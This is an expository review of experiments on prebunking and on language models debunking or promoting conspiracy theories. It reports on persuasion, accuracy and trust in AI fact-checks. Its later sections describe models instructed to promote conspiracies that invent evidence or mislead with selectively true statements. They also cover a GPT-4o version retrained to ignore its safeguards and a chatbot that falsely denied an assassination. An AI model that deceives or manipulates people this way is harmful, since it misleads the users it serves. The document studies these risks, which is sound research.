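The effect of warnings also weakens over time. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises experiments in which the protection fell most sharply in the first few days. One video still had an effect after 30 days, and people who remembered more of the lesson kept more of the benefit. Outside the laboratory, researchers have run such videos as adverts on YouTube. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, by van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), reports a trial that ran them as adverts on Instagram. Models can now write warnings too.

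### Discernment and general suspicion

Critics object that a warning about manipulation may simply make people doubt everything. To test this, an experiment has to show participants true items as well as false ones. If every item is false, someone who has learned to spot falsehoods will give the same answers as someone who now believes nothing.

The invented figures below show the difference. A hit is a false item that a participant doubts, and a false alarm is a true item that a participant doubts. Discernment is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

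| Participants | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Warning that only makes them suspicious | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Warning that only improves discernment | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Warning that does some of both | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

All three warnings raise the hit rate by the same amount. A researcher who reported only hits would call them equally successful, even though the first does not make people any better at telling true from false.

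### Thirteen surveys in the European Union

Biddlestone and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of warnings. They surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over in 12 EU countries in the autumn of 2024, about three months after the European elections. Each participant watched either a film of Lionel Messi's career highlights or a video about one of three techniques: scapegoating, taking information out of context, or discrediting an opponent with a personal attack. The warning videos came from a campaign by Google, its unit Jigsaw and the non-profit Moonshot, and staff of Jigsaw and Moonshot co-wrote the study. The main versions lasted 50 seconds, and participants in France, Germany and Italy could get a 20-second version instead.

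Participants then judged a mix of manipulative and clean items on the same topics. One manipulative item read "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!", while its clean counterpart gave a statistic about shopping addiction. Participants rated how manipulative each item was, said whether they would share it, and chose the technique it used from a list. The correct choice for clean items was "None of the above".

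The long videos improved discernment in the ratings a little, with d between 0.08 and 0.12. The supplement to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* gives average ratings on a seven-point scale. Manipulative scapegoating items averaged 4.50 among people who had watched the Messi video and 4.69 among people who had watched the long scapegoating video. Clean items averaged 3.85 and 3.88 respectively, which shows no sign of general suspicion. The improvement is real, but few people would notice it in themselves. Of the short videos, only the one about discrediting improved these ratings.

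The reported effect on naming the technique was much larger, up to d = 0.38, but that figure is misleading. After the long scapegoating video, participants named the technique correctly in 58% of manipulative items, compared with 45% in the control group. They also correctly judged fewer of the clean items to be clean, 41% compared with 48%. Biddlestone and colleagues calculated "technique discernment" by subtracting the percentage of clean items judged correctly from the percentage of manipulative items judged correctly. The score was −3 points in the control group and +17 after the video, partly because participants who saw the video wrongly saw the technique in more clean items. Someone who answered "scapegoating" every time would get the highest possible score. The share of all items that participants judged correctly rose only from 47% to 49%.

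All six videos made people more likely to see a technique in items that contained none. Biddlestone and colleagues call this a backfire effect and offer several explanations. Viewers may have applied the labels they had just learned too widely. The list of answers also included techniques that no video had explained, which may have confused people. The questions about items without a technique were not very reliable, and the researchers note that most of the backfire effects once reported for debunking turned out to be artefacts of such problems.

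The first explanation is the most convincing, and if it is correct, the critics are largely right. The control group chose from the same confusing list, so the list can explain the difference between the groups only if watching a video makes people more likely to choose a label. Unreliable questions add noise, but noise is unlikely to push the results for all six videos in the same direction.

The best evidence against general suspicion is that, after every video, participants said they were more willing than the control group to share non-manipulative items (d between 0.08 and 0.15). One video, the long one about scapegoating, also made them slightly more willing to share manipulative items. These results are intentions stated in a survey, and they may partly reflect a greater willingness to share anything after watching a video.

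Results also varied by country. The long scapegoating video clearly improved the ratings only in Germany and in Flemish-speaking Belgium. Some of this variation is to be expected, because the effect was small and each national sample had only a few hundred people per video. The researchers also dropped participants who failed attention checks, so those who remained had probably watched more carefully than an advert's audience would.

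### Other evidence on suspicion

Earlier experiments had similar results. *Tune in to the prebunking network* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested six other videos on about 3,200 people. All six helped viewers detect manipulative or fallacious items, but just two, the ones about polarisation and about straw-man arguments, improved discernment. Only the video about moving the goalposts seemed to make viewers distrust clean items more as well, so a failure to improve discernment need not mean that people became more suspicious. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information by d = 0.20.

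The clearest evidence that interventions can lower belief in true information comes from methods other than inoculation videos. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong realistic social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated several true and false claims. Nearly all the interventions lowered belief in the false claims, and most also lowered belief in the true ones. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland and mostly too small to confirm in Hong Kong. The researchers also tested versions designed to avoid the problem, such as a fact-check that focuses on the claim rather than the politician who made it, but these did not avoid it. The results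 show that ordinary fact-checks, which are what a model would usually write, can lower belief in true claims. They do not show that prebunking does, because the study did not test inoculation videos.

Hoes and colleagues add that increased doubt about true items matters more outside the laboratory, where true items far outnumber false ones. In Eady and colleagues' sample from before the 2016 election, the average user received about four posts a day from Russian accounts and 106 from national news media. If we assume for simplicity that the Russian posts were all false and the news posts all true, the participants in the table would make about 23 mistakes a day without a warning, nearly all of them by doubting true news. After the warning that increases doubt about both true and false items, they would catch more falsehoods but make between 27 and 28 mistakes a day, even though their discernment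 had improved by ten points.

Believing one dangerous falsehood may be worse than doubting several dull but true headlines. But when exposure to false claims is as concentrated as it was in 2016, there is a stronger case for warning people who are likely to see one soon than for warning everybody.

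## Laboratory experiments in which models correct or forewarn

In older experiments, psychologists showed every reader the same corrections. In 2024 David Rand, Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook tested whether a model could do better by responding to each person's reasons for their belief, and most later experiments copy their method.

### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept people who had in fact described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more, and randomly assigned some of them to three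 rounds of argument with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model each participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. After the conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the sentence again.

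Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. Press reports usually gave the result as a fall of about 20%, which measures the change against the starting level and does not mean that one believer in five gave up the theory. Someone who goes from 80 to 64 has fallen 16 points, or 20%, but still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

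Expressed as d, the effects were 1.15 and 0.79, far larger than the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for interventions against conspiracy theories. Part of that gap arises because the ratings all lay between 50 and 100 and so couldn't vary much. A fall of 16.8 points and a d of 1.15 imply a standard deviation of only about 15 points. The same fall in a more varied group would have produced a smaller d, so the figures in points are safer to rely on.

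The effect lasted much longer than that of the fact-checks Coppock and colleagues tested. Participants in the first experiment rated their belief in their theory again after ten days and two months, and on average it had not recovered. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The effect also spread a little to theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3.05 points after the debunking conversation and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. Belief in the theories that participants had already believed fell by 9.39 points, but it also fell by 3.32 points in the control group, where nobody had argued against them. High ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people answer twice, and without a control group the researchers would have attributed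 that drift to the model. In the second experiment, people who had argued with the model said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but they were not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting it.

The model was less effective with people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than the control group's.

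A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in example conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model had no web search, but most of the theories were old and people had already written a great deal against them. Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) got worse results in *Debunking with Dialogue?*, where they asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral to answer conspiracy theories using strategies from psychology. The replies were often generic or repetitive, dwelt too much on people's fears, and frequently contained invented facts, sources or figures. Those models are now well out of date, but age alone does not explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o. The task and the instructions probably matter too.

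About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the model argued against those as well. These participants' belief did not fall significantly, but there were only a couple of dozen of them, and the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The result therefore gives little assurance that a model instructed to debunk would leave true beliefs intact.

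### The correction to the data

In June 2026, *Science* issued a warning about the data in the study, which it had published. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that some of the reported values were hard to reproduce from the public files. The researchers then found that the screening rules described in the article differed from those in their analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. They reanalysed the raw data and told *Science* that the direction, statistical significance and approximate size of the results had not changed.

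They released the corrected data in September 2026. In the new version of the archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2,094 people pass the screening, compared with 2,190 in the original article, and 2,044 of those 2,094 gave both ratings. The archive's abstract still reports a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. It does not give the effect in points, so the figures in points above are the original ones.

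The researchers did the reanalysis themselves. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, however, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he and his students at Dartmouth College reproduced the result in two independent experiments. New experiments are more reassuring than a recalculation would be because they do not depend on the faulty files.

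### Which part of the conversation works

A conversation with a chatbot differs from an ordinary correction in that it is long and polite, comes from a machine that may seem neutral, and contains a lot of evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers and GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
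|---|---|
| As in the 2024 experiments | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be brief, which halved the length | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
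| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the original. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the basic effect, so some of the other features may still matter. The version without facts also differed in other ways, because the model told more stories and appealed more to empathy when it could not use evidence. A more skilful storyteller might have done better. Telling people in advance that the model was meant to change their minds made little difference, which is good news for anyone who intends to label such messages honestly.

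A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a full conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message from the model, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. A public fact-check on request is usually a single message too, but the message in the experiment answered reasons the participant had just typed out. A model replying under a post can respond only to the post, and people reading the thread may have other reasons for believing it. GPT-5.2 was no more persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo had been in 2024, although it is much more capable.

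Experiments on politically charged beliefs had similar results. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. One version of the model focused on information and another tailored its arguments to the participant's values, but both fact-checked the participant's claims. Both versions reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Belief fell most among those who held it most strongly, although they also had the most room to change.

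In another experiment, 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or were in one of two control groups. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief in the theory and made people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews more favourable towards them. Coppock and colleagues' fact-checks had hardly changed people's feelings, so this result is more hopeful for countering operations that aim to make one group hate another.

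These results suggest that models persuade mainly through evidence, meaning specific claims that bear on the person's reasons. The claims do not have to be true to persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models also raised belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to argue for them.

### Whether people think they are talking to a machine

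The choice between a labelled AI message and an undisclosed persona depends partly on whether people would believe the persona more. Two experiments produced conflicting results on this question.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o debate 955 people, telling some that they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points among people who had named a conspiracy theory and by 5 among those who had named another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The label made no detectable difference in either group. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so some of the fall may be regression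 to the mean, but that would affect both labels equally.

The smaller effect on ordinary false beliefs matters for influence operations because many of the stories they spread do not involve a conspiracy. A model may have less to rebut in a false report that a school has closed than in a conspiracy theory made up of a dozen claims.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 debate conspiracy theories about the pandemic with British and American adults who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. The final sample included 554 people. The researchers introduced the model either as an AI or as a person (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). To make the human label believable, they added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only in office hours. They expected the AI label to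 help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and by nearly twice as much with the human one. People also thought the supposed human was more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and care more about the source when the subject is their health. Another possible explanation is that the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left unusually trusting people in the group told they were talking to a human. The removed participants resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers had not measured how trusting they were. Boissin and colleagues kept the doubters in their main analysis and found no advantage for the human label.

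An operator who uses a false persona can therefore expect between no benefit and a few extra points, as long as nobody detects it. The labelled version worked in both experiments. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the conversation worked slightly better on people who trusted AI, but still lowered belief by 10.7 points among those whose trust was well below average.

### Events that are still unfolding

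If models change beliefs mainly by presenting evidence, they should struggle when there isn't any yet, as on the morning after the Kyiv monastery fire. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this after two shootings in the United States. The first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. Of the 789 participants, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the event, for example that somebody had staged it. The second took place about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042 people with such views. Participants debated their belief with a version of Google's Gemini, read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, or discussed cats and dogs with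 the model.

In both experiments, the debate lowered belief by about 7 points more than the chat about pets did. That is roughly half the effect on older theories in 2024. Readers of the fact sheet ended only about one point below the people who had discussed pets.

After the Trump shooting, the model partly made up for the lack of facts by relying less on evidence than it did with classic conspiracy theories and more on caution. It pointed out how little anyone knew and that an unanswered question is not proof of a plot. Belief in a cover-up fell, but trust in the official explanation did not rise, perhaps because there was hardly any explanation to trust. An honest answer on the first morning in Kyiv would have been similarly cautious.

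The contrast with the fact sheet also helps explain what "facts" means in these experiments. A general list of true statements had very little effect, while the single message GPT-5.2 wrote for an individual believer had most of the effect of a conversation. The comparison is rough because the topics and models differed, but it supports Rand's original argument that a rebuttal has to address the person's own reasons.

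The Kirk experiment also showed that a model can get recent news wrong. In 34 conversations, Gemini told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. About half of the study's 1,982 participants were assigned to that debate, so roughly one in thirty of them received the false claim. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, and removing them barely changed the immediate effects. Outside an experiment, a company whose chatbot denied a famous assassination would have created a false claim of its own, and conspiracy theorists could share screenshots of the denial. Both experiments also started days after the event, so they provide little evidence about the first hours.

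The researchers also tested whether one debate prepares people for the next conspiracy theory. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, they contacted their first group again. Among the 270 original believers who replied, those who had debated the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But in the larger, preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the earlier debate had no significant effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. It seemed to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the estimate fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for who had come back. Debunking one theory probably gives people only weak protection, if any, against the next.

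### Warnings written by a model

In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could write prebunking messages. In August 2024 they surveyed 4,293 registered American voters about five rumours, including that hackers had broken into voting technology and that dead or fictitious people filled the voter rolls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a short warning about each rumour. Half the participants read a warning, and the other half read an article Claude had written about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read an article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumour.

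On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had not been warned, and went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The warning thus mainly stopped the article from persuading people. The difference was about half a point (d = 0.23), and a smaller but significant difference remained a week later, when 82% of participants answered again. Republicans, Democrats and independents all benefited. The effect was clearest for the rumour about voter rolls, where the article raised belief by a full point without a warning and by 0.05 points with one.

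Warned participants also became more confident in true statements about elections, so the messages had not simply taught them to doubt everything they read on the subject. Immediately afterwards, their confidence that officials would count the national vote accurately was 0.19 points higher than the other group's, but this gain disappeared within a week. A campaign to make people distrust elections in general could still succeed even if they stopped believing any one rumour.

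Linegar and colleagues conclude that fully automated warnings work as well as those with human review, but their evidence is thin. The researchers rewrote the instructions for the voter fraud warning until the model's text needed no more editing, then used those instructions to generate the other four warnings automatically. The comparison is therefore between warnings about different rumours, some of which people found more believable than others to begin with. No participant read a warning written entirely by a human, so the experiment can't show whether the model does better or worse than a human writer.

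The model also had two advantages that it might lack in practice. First, it saw the misleading article before writing the warning, and participants read that article right after the warning. A real sender would have to guess which story was coming, and people might not see it until weeks later. Second, the model worked from a page on which the US government's cybersecurity agency answered common election rumours. That page has since gone offline, and there may be no equivalent for a new rumour or in a country whose government spreads the rumours itself.

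### Who took part

In nearly all of these experiments, the participants were Americans paid to answer surveys, and most stayed for the whole conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debate about their belief, compared with three who quit the chat about pets and none who quit the fact sheet. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged so that dropouts would not inflate the estimate, but people online are not paid to stay. Less attentive participants still changed their minds. In a supplementary test for the 2024 study, with respondents from a survey company known for inattentive panels, belief fell by 11 points more than in the control group.

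The experiments also relied on people's own reports of their beliefs. Someone might move the slider to please the researchers or to end the argument. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite work showing that this is rarely a problem in anonymous online studies, and it would not easily explain an effect that lasts two months. But a participant who reports less belief may keep sharing the same posts, and the 2024 study measured only what people intended to do.

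Few of the beliefs appear to have come from a current influence operation. The most popular subject in 2024 was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, with 15% of participants, according to Ballot and colleagues. People have had sixty years to gather rebuttals to those theories. A rumour that an operation invented last week has no such body of rebuttals, although its believers have also had less time to become attached to it. The experiments after the two shootings come closest to testing corrections of new rumours, but they covered whatever theories Americans held, regardless of who started them.

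The public version of the chatbot gives some idea of who uses it without being paid. Costello, Pennycook and Rand put it online as DebunkBot when they published the 2024 study, and news coverage brought more than 30,000 visitors within a few months. Most left without finishing. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from those who finished and agreed to share it. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% had not moved and 17% were more certain. There was no control group, and some visitors were obviously joking, so these figures don't reliably measure how well the chatbot worked. Among visitors who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% leaned Republican. More visitors had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma.

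## Experiments in which the model misleads or is not believed

A model that can talk people out of false beliefs might be just as good at talking people into them, unless true arguments are naturally more convincing. Researchers have tested this by giving the same model opposite instructions.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, average belief started at 55 out of 100, which left room for it to rise or fall. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

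The first three experiments included 2,724 people and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the researchers used a version that had been retrained to ignore its safeguards, and told it that it could lie and invent evidence. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o. Its safeguards made little difference, and it still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points, compared with a fall of 12.9 when the model argued against the theory.

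The first experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so it directly shows only that the two groups ended about 26 points apart. Costello and colleagues estimate how much belief rose in one group and fell in the other by relying on earlier experiments, in which conversations about unrelated topics barely changed belief. That seems reasonable, since people who start near the middle of a scale have little reason to drift.

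In the first experiment, the truth produced large shifts more often than falsehood did, a difference the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Participants nevertheless preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased. One likely reason for the preference is that people had picked theories they found half credible, so only the misleading model agreed with them. A company that adjusted its chatbot to suit users' ratings could therefore make it worse at correcting users' mistakes.

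Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended about 6 points below its starting level. These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, the correcting model had read the whole earlier conversation, and the researchers admitted the deception. Someone misled by an influence operation's chatbot is unlikely to have any of these advantages.

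### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models that were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when each model was told to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Average change in belief, in points | Share of its claims that were false |
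|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by almost two thirds. The instruction did not clearly weaken debunking, which still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to make the case it had been assigned. In those conversations, it often set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the ordinary model's.

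GPT-5.2 behaved like this without being told to. In 62.5% of conversations, it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. A developer can therefore build a model that favours accurate beliefs, but the other three companies had not done so. If one model refuses an operator, the operator can try another.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to publish it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. When the models promoted the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by at most 8.8 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model. Costello and colleagues suggest people are more careful about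 what they post than about what they privately believe. If so, this is good news for counterspeech, because the most successful influence operations depend on real people to pass their stories on. But nobody published anything in the experiment, and the participants had all been unsure of their theory to begin with, so the result may not hold for committed believers, who may be less careful about what they post.

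### Misleading with true statements

GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when it was required to be accurate. In the first three experiments, when the model promoted the theory, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. Psychologists call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

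A message about the Kyiv monastery could point out that Ukraine fires Patriot missiles, that the damage looked slight for a direct hit, and that the photographs of drone wreckage came from Ukraine's security service. Each statement is defensible, but together they suggest that a Ukrainian missile started the fire, because the message leaves out the Russian drones that were attacking the city at the time. The older research that *JANUS* (2026) draws on shows several other ways to mislead people with defensible statements. Equivalent descriptions of the same facts can lead people to different judgments, and the order of the arguments or the precision of a number can change how important a point seems.

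This limits what fact-checking a model's output can achieve, because a program that checked each sentence separately would approve the message about the monastery. Counterspeech can mislead in the same way if the model is told to win the argument, for instance by choosing only facts that embarrass the other side. A reviewer would also have to check what a message omits, which is harder to automate and more open to dispute.

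### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes these conversations persuasive. The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most successful strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Giving the models information about the person in advance added less than half a point. This is consistent with Rand's argument that a rebuttal must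 address the believer's own reasons, because a model without that information could still respond to whatever the person said.

The extra claims were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

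The inaccurate claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Similarly, in the results for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, although the proportion of its claims that were false was less than half of theirs. A plausible explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model pushed to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts using bad evidence.

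Tuning a counterspeech system to change as many minds as possible may make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a method that a company building such a system might use. They trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. With open-source models, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. That loss is small, but the gap between two versions of GPT-4o was larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training to show why.

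This kind of tuning could lead the model to make false claims even if nobody wanted it to lie, because the company would keep whatever worked. An influence operation could then quote those errors as proof that the corrections were propaganda. Belief change is also a poor target because talking someone out of a true belief counts as much as talking them out of a false one.

If false claims add nothing to persuasion, a developer should be able to remove them without making the model much less persuasive. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate did not clearly weaken its debunking. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, telling the model to be brief did not weaken it either, although that is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that making more claims is more persuasive. A developer should therefore tune the system for accuracy, limit it to claims it can support, and measure persuasion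 only afterwards.

### Wrong and uncertain verdicts

A model can also mislead people by mistake. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on this, in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw verdicts that ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, had given in March 2023 without web search.

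ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Its verdicts did not improve discernment. Among participants who always saw the verdicts, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points.

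The average does not show the harm in particular cases. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points, though this result is based on only two headlines.

The comparison with human fact-checks counts less against ChatGPT than it seems to. The human fact-checks were all correct, and DeVerna and colleagues tested them about a year later on a separate group of participants. Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from increasing belief in true headlines, and they barely changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT had confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance of producing the same benefit.

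In another group, participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines, including those ChatGPT had correctly called false. The verdicts may not have caused this, because people probably chose to see them for headlines they already found plausible. Still, the result suggests that people who request a fact-check don't always accept it.

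A newer experiment, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), had much better results. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned GPT-5.1 with web search about each one, and rated them again. The chatbot was right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the version and on whether the headline was true.

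| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

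When the chatbot gave a wrong verdict on a true headline, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The chatbot helped overall because it was usually right, and people showed little sign of noticing its mistakes. He and colleagues suspect their results differ from DeVerna's because their chatbot could search the web, their headlines were recent, and people could ask it questions instead of reading a fixed answer.

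Their chatbot's task was also easier than it would be with a new rumour, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbot was instructed to consult such sites where possible.

The two studies found different effects of an uncertain verdict. In DeVerna's experiment, it made people believe false headlines more. In He's study, it made people trust false headlines less, but in one of the two experiments it also lowered trust in true ones. Labeling a headline "unverifiable" without explanation is therefore risky. The cautious conversations about the Trump shooting worked better, perhaps because the model explained its uncertainty.

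People might learn from experience to ignore an unreliable model, but this seems to happen only if someone tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a model that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

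People in a preliminary test did no better than guessing on the questions, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage only when people were already confident in their answer. Most readers know as little about drone wreckage as these participants knew about physics, and nobody gives them the correct answer afterwards.

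### Perceived politics

He and colleagues also tested whether people would reject a fact-checker from the other side. One version of their chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and presented a left-leaning view, while the other did the same on the right. In the first experiment, everyone used both. The chatbot's politics made little difference to how much it lowered trust in false headlines. Its politics mattered mainly for true headlines that suited the other side. A correct verdict raised trust in those headlines less if people saw the chatbot as politically distant from them. In the second experiment, people could choose a version, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. A survey experiment on Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots on X, also examined the role of party.

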